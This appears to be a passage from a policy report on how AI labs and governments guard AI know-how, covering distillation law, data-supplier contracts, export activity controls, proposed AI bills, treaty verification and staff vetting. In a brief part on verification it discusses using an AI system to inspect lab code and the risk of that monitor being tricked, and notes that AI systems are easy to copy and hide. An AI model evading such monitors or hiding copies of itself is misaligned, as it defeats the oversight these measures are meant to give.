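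Under competition law, a company can usually refuse to deal with someone, but courts are more suspicious when it deals only on condition that the customer does not compete. A lab that excludes all Chinese-owned companies is therefore in a safer legal position than one that sells to a competitor and forbids it to train a model. In a suit over the exclusion, the lab could also focus on the customer's lies about its identity and would have less need to argue about who owns the model's answers.

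A lab could instead claim that distillation is trade secret misappropriation. It would have to identify a secret, and an answer that any paying customer can get is not obviously secret. Trade secret law also permits reverse engineering. The lab could reply that using a false identity is misrepresentation, which the federal Act lists as an improper means of getting a secret.

A lab could also point to the scale of the copying. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to copy much of a database of insurance quotes could be trade secret misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote online. Toner suggests that distillation might also be misappropriation if it recreates a competitor's training data. The best candidate for a trade secret is probably the reasoning that some models produce before they answer, if the lab hides it from customers.

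An account holder who distils a model to compete with it breaches the provider's terms of service, though a court may refuse to enforce them. Using a fake account to extract hidden reasoning may also violate trade secret law. A developer that trains on answers other people have posted online has probably done neither. Chinese developers are especially hard to sue, because a proxy service may have accepted the terms on its own behalf, and a US judgment has little force in China. The terms are most useful as grounds for closing accounts.

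Labs trained their models on other people's writing, usually without permission, and defend this as fair use. Henderson and Lemley think it unfair to let the same labs stop others from learning from the labs' models. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) accuses the US government of the same inconsistency. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) considers voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones.

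Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators than companies decide which uses of AI to forbid. A statute against large-scale extraction through false identities, for example, would cover the conduct that Anthropic described without affecting academics or customers who use a model openly.

### Contracts with firms that make training data

Labs can no longer get all the data they need by copying the web, so they pay specialist suppliers for experts' worked solutions and for simulated environments in which a model practises a task and receives a score. The supplier learns from such an order which skills the lab is working on and how it plans to teach them. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, a post for the supplier Scale AI, Fenkell (2026) notes that the data carries "the priorities of the labs that commissioned it".

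A contract that forbids a supplier to resell a dataset may still let it make a similar one for a competitor. In *Shadow Derivatives*, McCabe (2026) examines how AI contracts allocate what companies learn during a deal, and argues that lasting advantage comes more from accumulated learning than from any single output. A lab's contract should therefore specify whether the supplier may reuse the dataset's task designs and grading methods, for which customers, and after how long.

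The lab can ask to audit the supplier's files, but the supplier's contracts with other customers may forbid it from showing their datasets. Even if the lab saw those datasets, it could not easily prove that a grading method came from its own project. If it does find a breach, it can withhold payment, sue or end the contract. Losing a frontier lab's business would seriously hurt a supplier with only a few large customers.

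Some US suppliers also sell to Chinese developers. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) names Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing, and cites a Forbes estimate that China's six largest AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, this rough estimate came from two entrepreneurs in the business, who relied on estimates by Tencent and ByteDance executives. The newsletter also reports that Mercor earned about 2 percent of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese labs, that AfterQuery had at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers, and that Tencent had drawn up a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI.

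These sales are a more direct route than distillation, because the Chinese developer can order exactly what it needs. In November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House's China committee found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. According to Fenkell, Scale refuses such sales and has lost revenue as a result. Fenkell wants other suppliers to meet the same standard. Scale also sells to the US military and would benefit if the government shut out competitors that serve Chinese labs.

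*America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) proposes stopping the sales under existing law. The Justice Department already restricts bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China and several other countries. Its rule is based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block certain foreign transactions during a declared national emergency.

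Dagher proposes that the department write a similar rule for "covered AI development services". The rule would list types of data, such as experts' reasoning and simulated training environments, and name the foreign developers that suppliers may not serve. The department would keep both lists up to date. Unlike a lab's contract, the rule would bind every US supplier, including those that no lab had asked to turn away Chinese customers. Wilful violations of the Act can lead to up to 20 years in prison.

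Although data is easy to copy and send abroad, Dagher argues that suppliers are easier to supervise than an AI company with millions of users, because they have only a handful of well-known customers. Under existing law, people who report violations also receive 10 to 30 percent of the penalties, paid from a $300 million fund. These rewards could work well in an industry where a few firms employ tens of thousands of contractors each.

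The legal basis is less certain. The emergency powers law has an exception for "informational materials", such as books and films, and a ban on selling information raises free speech concerns. To avoid both problems, Dagher would cover only data that a supplier makes to a customer's specification, and leave out datasets that anyone can obtain. The distinction is sensible, but a supplier would still have a reasonable case against the rule, because a collection of experts' written solutions resembles a book more closely than a file of medical records does.

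Chinese labs could also respond by hiring the same experts directly, buying from suppliers in other countries, or distilling more. Dagher accepts that some data would still reach China and argues that raising the price is worthwhile. This argument seems right for complex simulated environments, which take skilled teams to build, but is less convincing for simple question-and-answer data, which a developer can get from another company's model.

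A ban on sales also does nothing to prevent theft. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* argues that the April breach at Mercor threatens the lead that specialised data gives US labs. To reduce such losses, a lab can require suppliers to store each customer's data separately, delete it when a project ends and report a break-in within days.

### The Microsoft and G42 agreement

A government can also rely on a company's contract to protect technology in another country. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and that G42 would run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. US officials had worried about G42's links to Chinese companies such as Huawei and took part in the negotiations.

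The companies called the security terms an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, but it is a contract between the two companies, backed by assurances to the US and UAE governments. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. The terms also cover physical and computer security, export rules and checks on who uses the services. The full text is not public, so outsiders can't tell how precise these duties are.

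Microsoft is the main enforcer. Its president, Brad Smith, who joined G42's board as part of the deal, told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. Most countries, including the UAE, have signed a treaty that commits their courts to enforcing foreign arbitration awards. Microsoft could therefore pursue G42's assets in many countries, whereas labs struggle to enforce court judgments against engineers abroad.

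Microsoft's role is also the arrangement's main weakness. Its board seat gives it information about G42, but a public dispute could hurt its investment in the company. The US government has separate leverage because G42 and Microsoft need export licences for advanced chips. In 2024 the Commerce Department let Microsoft ship such chips to a UAE data centre on condition that it kept out people from arms-embargoed countries and organisations on the Entity List.

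Public evidence of compliance is indirect. In November 2025 Microsoft disclosed that it had received licences to send the UAE more chips, equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s. That month the Commerce Department also authorised G42 itself to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's much newer GB300s. Two administrations were satisfied enough to approve more exports, but such decisions also depend on diplomacy and trade, and no independent audit of G42's compliance is publicly known.

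The agreement gives G42 a continuing reason to comply, since it wants more chips and could lose the next shipment if it breaches the agreement. That incentive would weaken if G42 could buy comparable chips elsewhere. Penalties also cannot undo what G42's engineers have already learned from working with Microsoft's.

### Security as a condition of government contracts

Governments can also set security requirements for the AI they buy. Section 1513 of the US National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Defense Department to develop a framework of physical and computer security standards for its AI contractors. The framework must address disloyal insiders, supply chain weaknesses, tampering and theft. It applies to the AI systems the department acquires and their components, including source code, model weights and the methods used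 to develop them. It could therefore protect training methods that are not on any export control list.

The Act gave the department until mid-June 2026 to report its progress to Congress. The section's requirements bind contractors only when the department writes them into its contracts.

The department already has a way to check and punish poor security. Contractors that handle certain sensitive information must meet 110 security requirements, and the department is phasing in assessments by outside examiners. A contractor that falsely claims to comply may be liable under the False Claims Act for three times the government's loss, and an employee who reports the fraud can receive a share of the money recovered. In 2025 the defence company Raytheon and the buyer of one of its businesses paid $8.4 million to settle such allegations.

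A procurement rule can also restrict a contractor's other business. Representative Michael McCaul told the New York Post that data suppliers should lose government work if they help companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which has included Tencent since January 2025. The defence act for fiscal 2024 provides a precedent. Under it, some consulting firms that want Pentagon contracts must either have no consulting contracts with the Chinese government and certain related bodies or keep a plan for managing the conflict of interest.

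McCaul's condition would be simpler to adopt than Dagher's rule because the government can choose its own suppliers. But it would affect only companies that want government business, so a supplier with $50 million in Chinese revenue and no defence work could ignore it.

Large labs can also turn down defense contracts. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, a small amount compared with their other earnings. If the new requirements meant rebuilding a lab's entire security system, the lab might decline the work or protect only the copy of a model that the military uses. In either case, its training methods would be no safer than before. Small companies may want the contract but be unable to afford the security.

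### Passing duties down to subcontractors

A customer normally can't enforce its security terms against its supplier's subcontractors, because it has no contract with them. The usual solution is a "flow-down" clause, which requires the supplier to put the same duties into its subcontracts. For example, a contractor bound by the main US defence clause on computer security must include that clause in any subcontract that involves the protected information, and the subcontractor must do the same in its own subcontracts.

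Suppose a lab hires a data supplier, the supplier hires a staffing firm, and the staffing firm hires a physicist to write problems. The lab's contract should require the supplier to bind the staffing firm to confidentiality, and to make the firm bind the physicist in turn. It should also make the supplier liable for breaches by either of them, because otherwise the lab might have no one worth suing. If the lab wants to inspect the staffing firm or sue it directly, the supplier's contract with the firm has to give the lab that right.

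If each company in such a chain has 72 hours to tell the next, news of a break-in at the staffing firm may take six days to reach the lab. The defence clause avoids this delay by requiring subcontractors to report directly to the Defense Department within 72 hours of discovering an incident. A lab can ask its subcontractors to report directly to it on the same deadline.

Flow-down clauses do not ensure that tens of thousands of contractors will keep secrets. The supplier can limit what each one could leak by dividing the work, so that a physicist, for example, sees the problems but not the grading method or the name of the lab.

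## Licensing technical assistance and work for foreign employers

An activity control requires a person to have a licence for certain activities, so a government can use it to restrict some of the people whom contracts can't bind. It can apply even when an engineer takes no documents abroad and spends a month helping a foreign weapons programme with the programme's own equipment.

Activity controls suit tacit knowledge because a regulator has to show who helped whom and with what, not which information crossed the border. These controls can therefore also prohibit work that reveals nothing secret.

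### The US rule on "U.S. persons"

The main US example is section 744.6 of the Export Administration Regulations. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) traces it to 1991, when the government restricted Americans' help to foreign nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons programmes. BIS extended the restrictions to military intelligence in January 2021. The text in force in August 2026 is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, under *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*.

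According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the term "U.S. person" covers US citizens, permanent residents and refugees wherever they are; companies organised under US law and their foreign branches; and anyone physically in the United States. A Chinese citizen on a work visa at a California lab is therefore a U.S. person while she is in the country. If she returns to Beijing and joins a lab, the rule no longer applies to her, although it would still bind an American who took the same job. This leaves a large gap for AI, since researchers returning home are an obvious route for know-how to reach foreign labs.

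The rule forbids U.S. persons to "support" certain activities without a licence. Support includes moving foreign-made goods, software or technology to a listed end use, or making such a transfer easier. It also includes any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" that end use. This last part covers know-how, because it applies even to consultants and employees who transfer no goods, software or technology.

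The listed end uses are:

- nuclear explosive devices, outside a list of exempt countries;
- missiles, in certain countries;
- chemical or biological weapons, anywhere;
- whole plants for making certain chemical weapons ingredients, outside a group of allied countries;
- military intelligence, in China, Russia and several other countries.

The country lists change with diplomatic relations. The United Arab Emirates came off the missile list in July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* links the change to the country's status as a major US defence partner.

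"Military intelligence" is also a narrow category, covering only the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of a country's armed forces. It leaves out most of an army and all civilian spy agencies. In December 2022 Congress let BIS control Americans' work for any foreign military, security or intelligence service. In July 2024 BIS proposed extending the rule to military users in general and to more intelligence services, but the August 2026 text does not include this change. Section 744.6 would probably not cover an American who helped an ordinary Chinese army unit plan its deliveries, though the arms regulations might.

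A person "knows" of an end use if they are aware of a high probability of it or deliberately avoid finding out. BIS can also require a licence by telling a person that an activity "could involve" a listed end use. It can do this by telephone, with written confirmation within two working days.

BIS refuses a licence for work that would materially contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and it normally refuses one for military intelligence. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

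### Chipmaking since October 2022

In October 2022 BIS used its power to notify people of licence requirements on an industry-wide scale. It told all U.S. persons that they needed a licence to give certain help to advanced chip plants in China, because that help could involve weapons of mass destruction. BIS reasoned that the plants make chips for supercomputers, which can help to design weapons. Gibson Dunn judged in *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022) that the wider package, which also restricted chips and machines, was effectively an embargo.

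Under this extension, an engineer needs a licence if she knows the equipment she services is for a plant that makes advanced chips, even if she has no reason to suspect a weapons programme. CSET points out that the extension gave such work the same legal status as helping to build a nuclear weapon, but takes no position on whether that was wise.

The restriction covers people who approve shipments of foreign-made items to the plants, deliver them, or service them there. It exempts clerical work, such as preparing financial documents. It now also exempts people who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, unless a Chinese company owns most of the business. As a result, it now mainly affects Americans employed by Chinese firms.

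Companies reacted within days. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported that Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, American makers of chipmaking machines, had begun or were preparing to withdraw staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of memory chips. YMTC then asked its own American staff in core technical jobs to leave. TelecomLead's *China's YMTC asks US employees to leave due to chip export restrictions* reports that it was unclear how many employees this affected, and that the equipment maker Naura told its American employees to stop development work. The headline of Fox Business' *Chinese chip maker fires all American workers* overstates the facts in the article.

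The best-known figure for how many people the rule might affect comes from the Wall Street Journal, which found at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies (Geek News Central's *American Executives Working in China Affected by U.S. Chip Restrictions* (2022)). Gordon (2022), in *Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms*, put the number of executives who might be affected in the hundreds. The number who actually left is unknown.

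Departures took much longer at AMEC, a Shanghai maker of chipmaking machines. Six of its senior executives and key researchers were US citizens, including its founder, Gerald Yin (Asia Business Daily, *What about US export controls*). Two American directors left its board months after the rule, citing "personal reasons" (Zhang, *Tech war*). Two other Americans later lost their status as core technical staff (Shen, *China's top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside*).

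Some people stayed in their jobs, and TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working for Chinese semiconductor companies* mentions reports of Chinese Americans who had to give up their U.S. citizenship to do so. Anyone who gives up citizenship and remains in China is no longer a U.S. person, so the rule ends up removing people from its own coverage while the Chinese company keeps their know-how.

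The withdrawals show that an activity control can work quickly without much policing, at least when large companies with American business have to obey it. Their effect on Chinese chipmaking is harder to judge because the same package introduced limits on machines. The episode is also an imperfect guide to AI. A chip plant depends on visiting engineers from a few foreign machine makers, while a Chinese AI lab trains models mostly with its own staff, so there are fewer Americans to withdraw.

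### The 2025 statement on training AI models

On 13 May 2025, BIS explained in a policy statement how the existing rule applies to AI (BIS, 2025). A U.S. person may need a licence to provide any support or service that may help train an AI model for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country, if the person knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

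A condition about weapons and military intelligence limits the paragraph about U.S. persons, but it appears in an earlier sentence that introduces the whole list of activities. Without that sentence, the paragraph seems to cover helping any Chinese company train any model. A cautious lawyer could still advise an American to turn down all such work, because a general-purpose model may end up with military customers its developer did not expect. According to the statement, a foreign company may also be added to the Entity List for training a model that could support weapons or military intelligence, even if nobody broke the regulations.

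The US government now controls chips more strictly than advice. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule on remote access can require a licence for chips that serve Chinese companies, however the companies use them. An American who helps those companies keep a training job running on the chips needs a licence only if she knows about a weapons or military-intelligence use.

### A consultant in Singapore

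Suppose an American engineer who used to plan training jobs at a frontier lab now lives in Singapore and consults for an AI company in Shanghai. Section 744.6 still applies to her because she is a U.S. citizen. Her advice is a service, so it counts as support that requires a license if she knows it may benefit a listed end use.

| The job | Licence needed under section 744.6? |
|---|---|
| Fixing stalled training jobs for a commercial chatbot | No |
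| The same work, after the client tells her that a military intelligence bureau will use the model | Yes, and BIS would normally refuse it |
| The same work for the bureau, after she asks the client not to tell her who its customers are | Yes, because deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge |
| The chatbot work, after BIS tells her that it could involve military intelligence | Yes |
| Servicing foreign-made machines at the client's advanced chip plant | Yes, whatever the chips are for |

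In the first case, she could teach the client everything she knows about running a large cluster without needing a licence under Section 744.6, because the section restricts help given to certain users and a commercial AI lab is not one of them. It would not apply even if she revealed her old lab's secret training recipe, though that lab could sue her.

BIS could change this without waiting for Congress by announcing, as it did for chip plants, that help with large training jobs at Chinese labs could involve weapons or military intelligence. That would cover her consulting as well as full-time jobs. It would also require BIS to treat ordinary commercial software as a possible weapons project because of what someone might later do with it.

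It is less clear whether the rule applies if she only explains published papers. CSET says that the controls apply even when the underlying technology is open source or comes from published research. BIS wrote in 2024 that its longstanding policy was the opposite, and proposed an explicit exclusion. The current regulation has such an exclusion for the chipmaking restrictions, but the exclusion expressly does not limit the older prohibitions on weapons and military intelligence. BIS's stated policy would support her, but the wording of the regulation would not.

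CSET also argues that these controls are not a prior restraint under the First Amendment, because they restrict a person's activities rather than the information that person releases. This argument is too quick, because a consultant's work may consist entirely of talking. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court considered a ban on giving training or expert advice to designated terrorist organisations. The plaintiffs wanted to teach such groups how to use international law peacefully. The court accepted that the ban restricted their speech but upheld it 6–3, partly because people could still speak independently about the groups.

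A rule against working for a foreign military intelligence bureau would have a good chance of being upheld under that decision, but a rule against advising any Chinese AI company would be harder to defend because the recipients are much more varied. A rule that stopped the engineer from publishing would also face the objections raised in *Bernstein*.

### Rules for nuclear, military and intelligence expertise

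Section 744.6 applies only where no other federal agency requires a licence. The Energy Department's rule for nuclear power, known as Part 810, covers documents as well as technical assistance such as training, consulting and passing on working knowledge. Americans have general permission to help with many civilian projects in dozens of partner countries, but they need specific approval for China.

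Szuhsiung Ho, an American nuclear engineer, was sentenced to two years in prison in 2017 for breaking this rule. Without the department's approval, he had recruited experts in the United States to help a Chinese state nuclear company with reactor components and computer codes. His case closely resembles that of the consultant in Singapore, except that a specialist can recognise a nuclear reactor project from the work itself. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the reactors were for weapons.

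The arms regulations require approval for "defence services", which include helping or training a foreigner to develop, make or use a listed weapon. CSET notes that this covers an American who uses an unrestricted AI system to help a foreigner build a better weapon. Here too, the helper can usually recognise what triggers the approval requirement.

These rules also applied to Project Raven, in which former American intelligence staff helped the United Arab Emirates hack its targets' phones and computers. Some of them worked first for an American contractor that had State Department approval, then moved to an Emirati company that did not. In 2021 three of the men agreed to pay a total of about $1.7 million to avoid prosecution for computer crimes and for providing defence services without a licence.

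Congress responded by restricting where intelligence staff can work after they leave. For 30 months, people who held certain posts may not do security-related work for any foreign government, or for a company it controls or largely finances, without a waiver. The ban is permanent for China, Russia and a few other countries. Former staff must also report such jobs for a period after they leave.

This is the closest precedent for restricting former frontier lab staff, because it depends on what someone had access to and does not require proof that they revealed anything. But people who take intelligence jobs know they are entering government service with lifelong duties of secrecy, while an AI researcher who joined a private company to work on a chatbot accepted no similar duties. A fair version for AI would apply only to people who receive access after the law takes effect, and would compensate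 those who lose work because of it.

Australia passed the Defence Amendment (Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets) Act in 2024 after reports that Western military pilots were training Chinese ones. Former defence staff now need permission to work for a foreign military or government, except those of some close allies. Other citizens and permanent residents need permission to train these militaries and governments in military tactics or listed military technology. The law would not normally apply to an Australian who joined a private Chinese AI lab.

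| Rule | Whom it binds | What needs permission | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| US section 744.6 | U.S. persons | Support for listed weapons, military intelligence or advanced chip plants in certain countries | 20 years |
| US Part 810 | People and companies under US jurisdiction | Help with foreign reactors or the production of nuclear material | 10 years, or life if the aim was to harm the US or give a foreign country an advantage |
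| US arms regulations | U.S. persons | Help or training for foreigners on listed weapons | 20 years |
| US limits on former intelligence staff | People who held certain posts | Security-related work for foreign governments | 5 years |
| Australia's 2024 Act | Former defence staff; for training, other citizens and permanent residents too | Work for foreign militaries and governments; military training | 20 years |
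| EU dual-use regulation | People and companies based in the EU | Help with listed items for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses | Set by each member state |
| UK export control order | People in the UK and UK persons abroad | Help with anything intended for weapons of mass destruction | 10 years |

The EU's rule defines technical assistance broadly enough to include advice over the telephone. A provider who knows of a prohibited use must notify the national authority, which decides whether to require a licence. But the rule covers only assistance related to items on the EU's list of technologies with civilian and military uses, so it normally doesn't cover help with an unlisted AI training method. The UK's rule covers help with anything, listed or not, but only when the purpose is a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon or a missile that could deliver one.

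These differences weaken the American rule. If BIS stopped the engineer in Singapore from advising her client, a European with similar experience could take the contract. In *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Wolf (2024), who ran the Commerce Department's export controls under President Obama, explains that allied countries designed their export laws around the weapons concerns of the 1990s and often lack the legal power to go further. He warns that controls imposed by the United States alone eventually become counterproductive because they reward companies for developing technology elsewhere without Americans. He also says BIS lacks the resources to evaluate most of its controls properly.

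### Bills to extend the controls to AI

The ENFORCE Act, a bipartisan House bill of May 2024, would have extended BIS's authority over Americans' activities to cover work on certain AI systems. BIS could then have required Americans to get a licence before helping a foreign lab develop such a system, even without any sign of a weapons programme. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3, but the full House never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

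The bill's temporary definition covered systems that could pose serious security risks, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, and systems that someone could modify to pose such risks. This describes the danger sensibly, but an engineer deciding whether to take a job would struggle to apply it, because she would have to predict the abilities of a model that did not exist yet. A threshold based on training compute would be clearer, although it would become outdated as methods improved.

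Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader ban in January 2025, days after American technology shares fell in response to the success of DeepSeek's models. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would prohibit trade in AI technology with China and bar Americans from doing AI research there or with Chinese organisations. It has not become law.

Hawley's bill would ban cooperation with all users, which would avoid the difficult question of which ones are military. It would therefore cover the consultant in Singapore even in the first case in the table, as well as an American professor writing a paper with Chinese colleagues on how to stop AI systems from deceiving people. Such a paper would reveal little that a lab wanted to keep secret, and the United States might benefit if Chinese developers used it. A court that accepted a ban on advising terrorist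 organisations might not accept one that covered openly published academic work with an entire country.

China could also respond with similar restrictions on its own citizens. In October 2025 it barred them from helping foreign rare-earth projects without permission, then suspended the measure a month later. Many researchers at American AI labs are Chinese citizens, so the United States has more to lose if the two countries restrict people than if they restrict chips.

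A narrower law could name the foreign labs concerned and cover only paid or directed help with large training jobs. This limit would leave out informal advice from friends, which is hard to police. The law could also exempt publication, teaching and safety work, and require the government to answer each license application within, say, 30 days. Americans could check the list of labs before accepting a contract instead of having to guess a client's military connections. The list would need regular updating, because a lab could set up a new company to do the hiring.

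### International limits on AI research

Some researchers want to restrict AI research at home as well as abroad. Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement, led by the United States and China, to prevent the creation of superintelligence until it is safe. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, require approval for those above 10^22, and restrict research that could advance AI towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist. The agreement would also mean giving up the US lead in AI, which most supporters of controls on assistance want to preserve.

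The draft would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s, running at the 40 percent of top speed assumed earlier, perform about 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second and would need about five years to reach the size at which the draft bans training jobs. But about half of the algorithmic innovations that Barnett studied took fewer than roughly 10^21 operations, which the same chips could perform in two days. Limits on chips can therefore stop someone from training a very large model in secret, but they can't stop much of the research into better methods, so an agreement has to restrict the researchers' work directly.

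Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with restrictions of this kind, but does not decide which research to ban. Many of these methods would be equally useful for enforcing a national rule on foreign assistance, because a government would also need to find out what experts are working on.

Whistleblowers are among the most promising ways to detect violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for reporting secret AI projects, and asylum for informants and their families. Intelligence agencies could also look for unusual hiring or chip rentals. Both methods can reveal a hidden team, but a single consultant who gives advice by video call is harder to detect because she has few colleagues who could report her and may not rent any chips.

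Interviews and inspections have precedents in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors question staff and demand access to any site at short notice, though no country has used the short-notice power. Scher also considers lie detectors, which the CIA and the NSA use on their own staff, but notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable. A cheap alternative is to require several employees from different departments to certify that their company is doing no banned research. This would do more to deter careless companies than to deter a determined government.

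Known AI companies are easier to monitor. Inspectors could work inside them full time, as they have at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. They could review research plans in advance, check papers before publication, or put monitoring software on employees' computers. They could also examine large training jobs for undisclosed methods. Someone who developed a better method in a hidden laboratory would then struggle to use it on a large, monitored cluster.

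Inspection could spread know-how. An inspector who reads a lab's training code may learn the short insight that the lab is trying to keep from other countries, and can remember it as easily as an employee can. Scher would prefer to have an AI system read the code and report only whether it breaks the rules. The inspected company and the foreign government would both have to trust that system, and Scher lists several unsolved problems, including how to prove that it has reviewed all the code and that nobody has tricked it.

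The law could have an effect even if detection remained poor. Scher estimates that a criminal ban would reduce total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, because most people and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative. The rapid withdrawals from Chinese chip plants make a large effect plausible, but those companies answered to one government and had other customers. A state that wanted to continue in secret could protect its researchers from prosecution and pay them well.

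Such a state may also need fewer researchers as AI systems take over their work. Scher expects fewer moral and legal objections to monitoring AI systems closely than to monitoring people. But AI systems are easier to copy and hide, and small ones may run on ordinary, unmonitored computers.

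## Vetting staff, restricting movement and giving specialists reasons to stay

Because informal assistance is hard to detect, labs and governments also try to act earlier, on the people who hold the know-how. A lab can vet employees before giving them access to secrets. A state can refuse visas to foreign researchers, stop its own specialists from leaving, or try to make them want to stay.

In April 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley pressed nine AI companies on how they detect and guard against Chinese espionage (Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026)). Feith told Congress that much of the most sensitive US technology used to be in government laboratories and military facilities, and that counterintelligence has to follow it into private companies.

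### Technology control plans

Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used technology control plans for decades to employ foreigners without breaking the deemed-export rule. BIS looks for six elements in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A good plan leaves most employees free to do their jobs and isolates the few tasks that need a licence.

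In July 2026, Khawam and Schnabel described in Just Security how a frontier lab could adapt the model. The largest change would be to log what employees ask the lab's AI models and what the models answer. Companies in other industries log who opened which stored file, but a lab employee could obtain controlled information that was never in any file by asking an unreleased model for it. The logs would deter misuse, help detect it, and give the lab evidence if it has to report a violation.

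Intruders would want such logs. Researchers use internal models to discuss their experiments, so a full record of those conversations would be one of the best collections of a lab's methods. The lab would have to guard the logs as closely as its training code and delete them once they are no longer useful.

### Matching the checks to the access

The proposal follows the US government's practice of grading jobs by how much damage the holder could do.

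| What the employee can do | Checks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status, and a search of government lists of restricted people and organisations |
| Query unreleased models, or test whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks | The same, plus a review of "substantive contacts" |
| Move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards | The same, plus a detailed questionnaire, a review of foreign influence and money troubles, and continuing checks |

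The "substantive contacts" test comes from the arms regulations, which apply it to organisations that hold US defence data. The employer checks for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, business or financial ties there, and other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion. Nationality alone does not bar an employee from access.

The test is fairer than a ban based on citizenship, but in practice it can come close to one. A researcher who phones her parents in Chengdu every Sunday has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, as do most Chinese researchers abroad. To keep the test useful, reviewers have to treat those calls differently from unexplained payments or meetings with officials. They should also ask about American-born staff who consult for foreign companies.

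The suggested tiers follow export law, so they depend mainly on access to models and weights. They would miss an engineer who has no access to the weights but knows which training method worked at full scale. A lab that wants to protect its algorithmic secrets would need to place the people who know them in the second or third tier as well.

Checks at hiring are also not enough. Linwei Ding had been at Google for about three years before a Chinese start-up approached him, so a search of government lists when Google hired him would have found nothing. A later review of business ties and travel might have revealed his own company in China, if he had answered honestly or someone had checked.

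Even a good review will mostly flag honest people. Suppose five of a lab's 1,000 employees would pass secrets to an outsider. A review that flags 80 percent of such people, and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else, would flag four of the five and about 50 innocent colleagues, so only about 7 percent of those flagged would be real risks. If the lab reviewed only the 50 people in its most sensitive jobs, it would wrongly flag two or three. A flag is therefore a reason to ask more questions or narrow someone's access, but a poor reason to dismiss them.

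Labs must still obtain any required export licences for staff they have vetted. A Chinese national may need a deemed-export licence for a job involving listed technology, and Just Security notes that the licence exceptions for nationals of partner countries have no equivalent for China. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, and the lab must keep the employee away from the controlled work until BIS decides. The arms regulations are stricter, and the policy under them is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. A lab may therefore have to keep these employees out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, though not out of model development in general.

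### California's disclosure law and federal help

Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act regulates background reports. An employer that orders such a report from an outside firm must tell the person in writing what the inquiry covers, get written consent, and let the person ask for a copy.

Lyons (2026), a former CIA officer who now works against economic espionage, objects in *Stealth Stealing*, his testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, that employers cannot sensibly show a job candidate a counterintelligence assessment. A spy who read it would learn what gave them away, and perhaps who informed on them.

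The law also protects people from mistakes. Many Chinese names become identical when written in the Latin alphabet, so an investigator can easily attribute one person's military research to another, who can't point out the error without seeing the report.

The federal government could help by doing the sensitive part of vetting itself. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, sharing intelligence on threats and protecting data centres, so agencies can comply without vetting anyone.

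Just Security favours an arrangement in which an agency would hold the intelligence and give the lab only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override California's procedures for a short list of sensitive AI jobs. Either change would subject employees to decisions based on evidence they can't see. People who lose a government security clearance can normally get a statement of reasons and appeal. A scheme for AI labs could offer the same, with an independent reviewer cleared to see the intelligence.

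Federal employment law sets another limit. Employers generally may not discriminate by national origin, and export rules do not exempt them. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export checks had required permanent residents to provide unnecessary documents. A lab that stopped hiring people born in China would take a much larger legal risk.

### Visa limits in the United States and Britain

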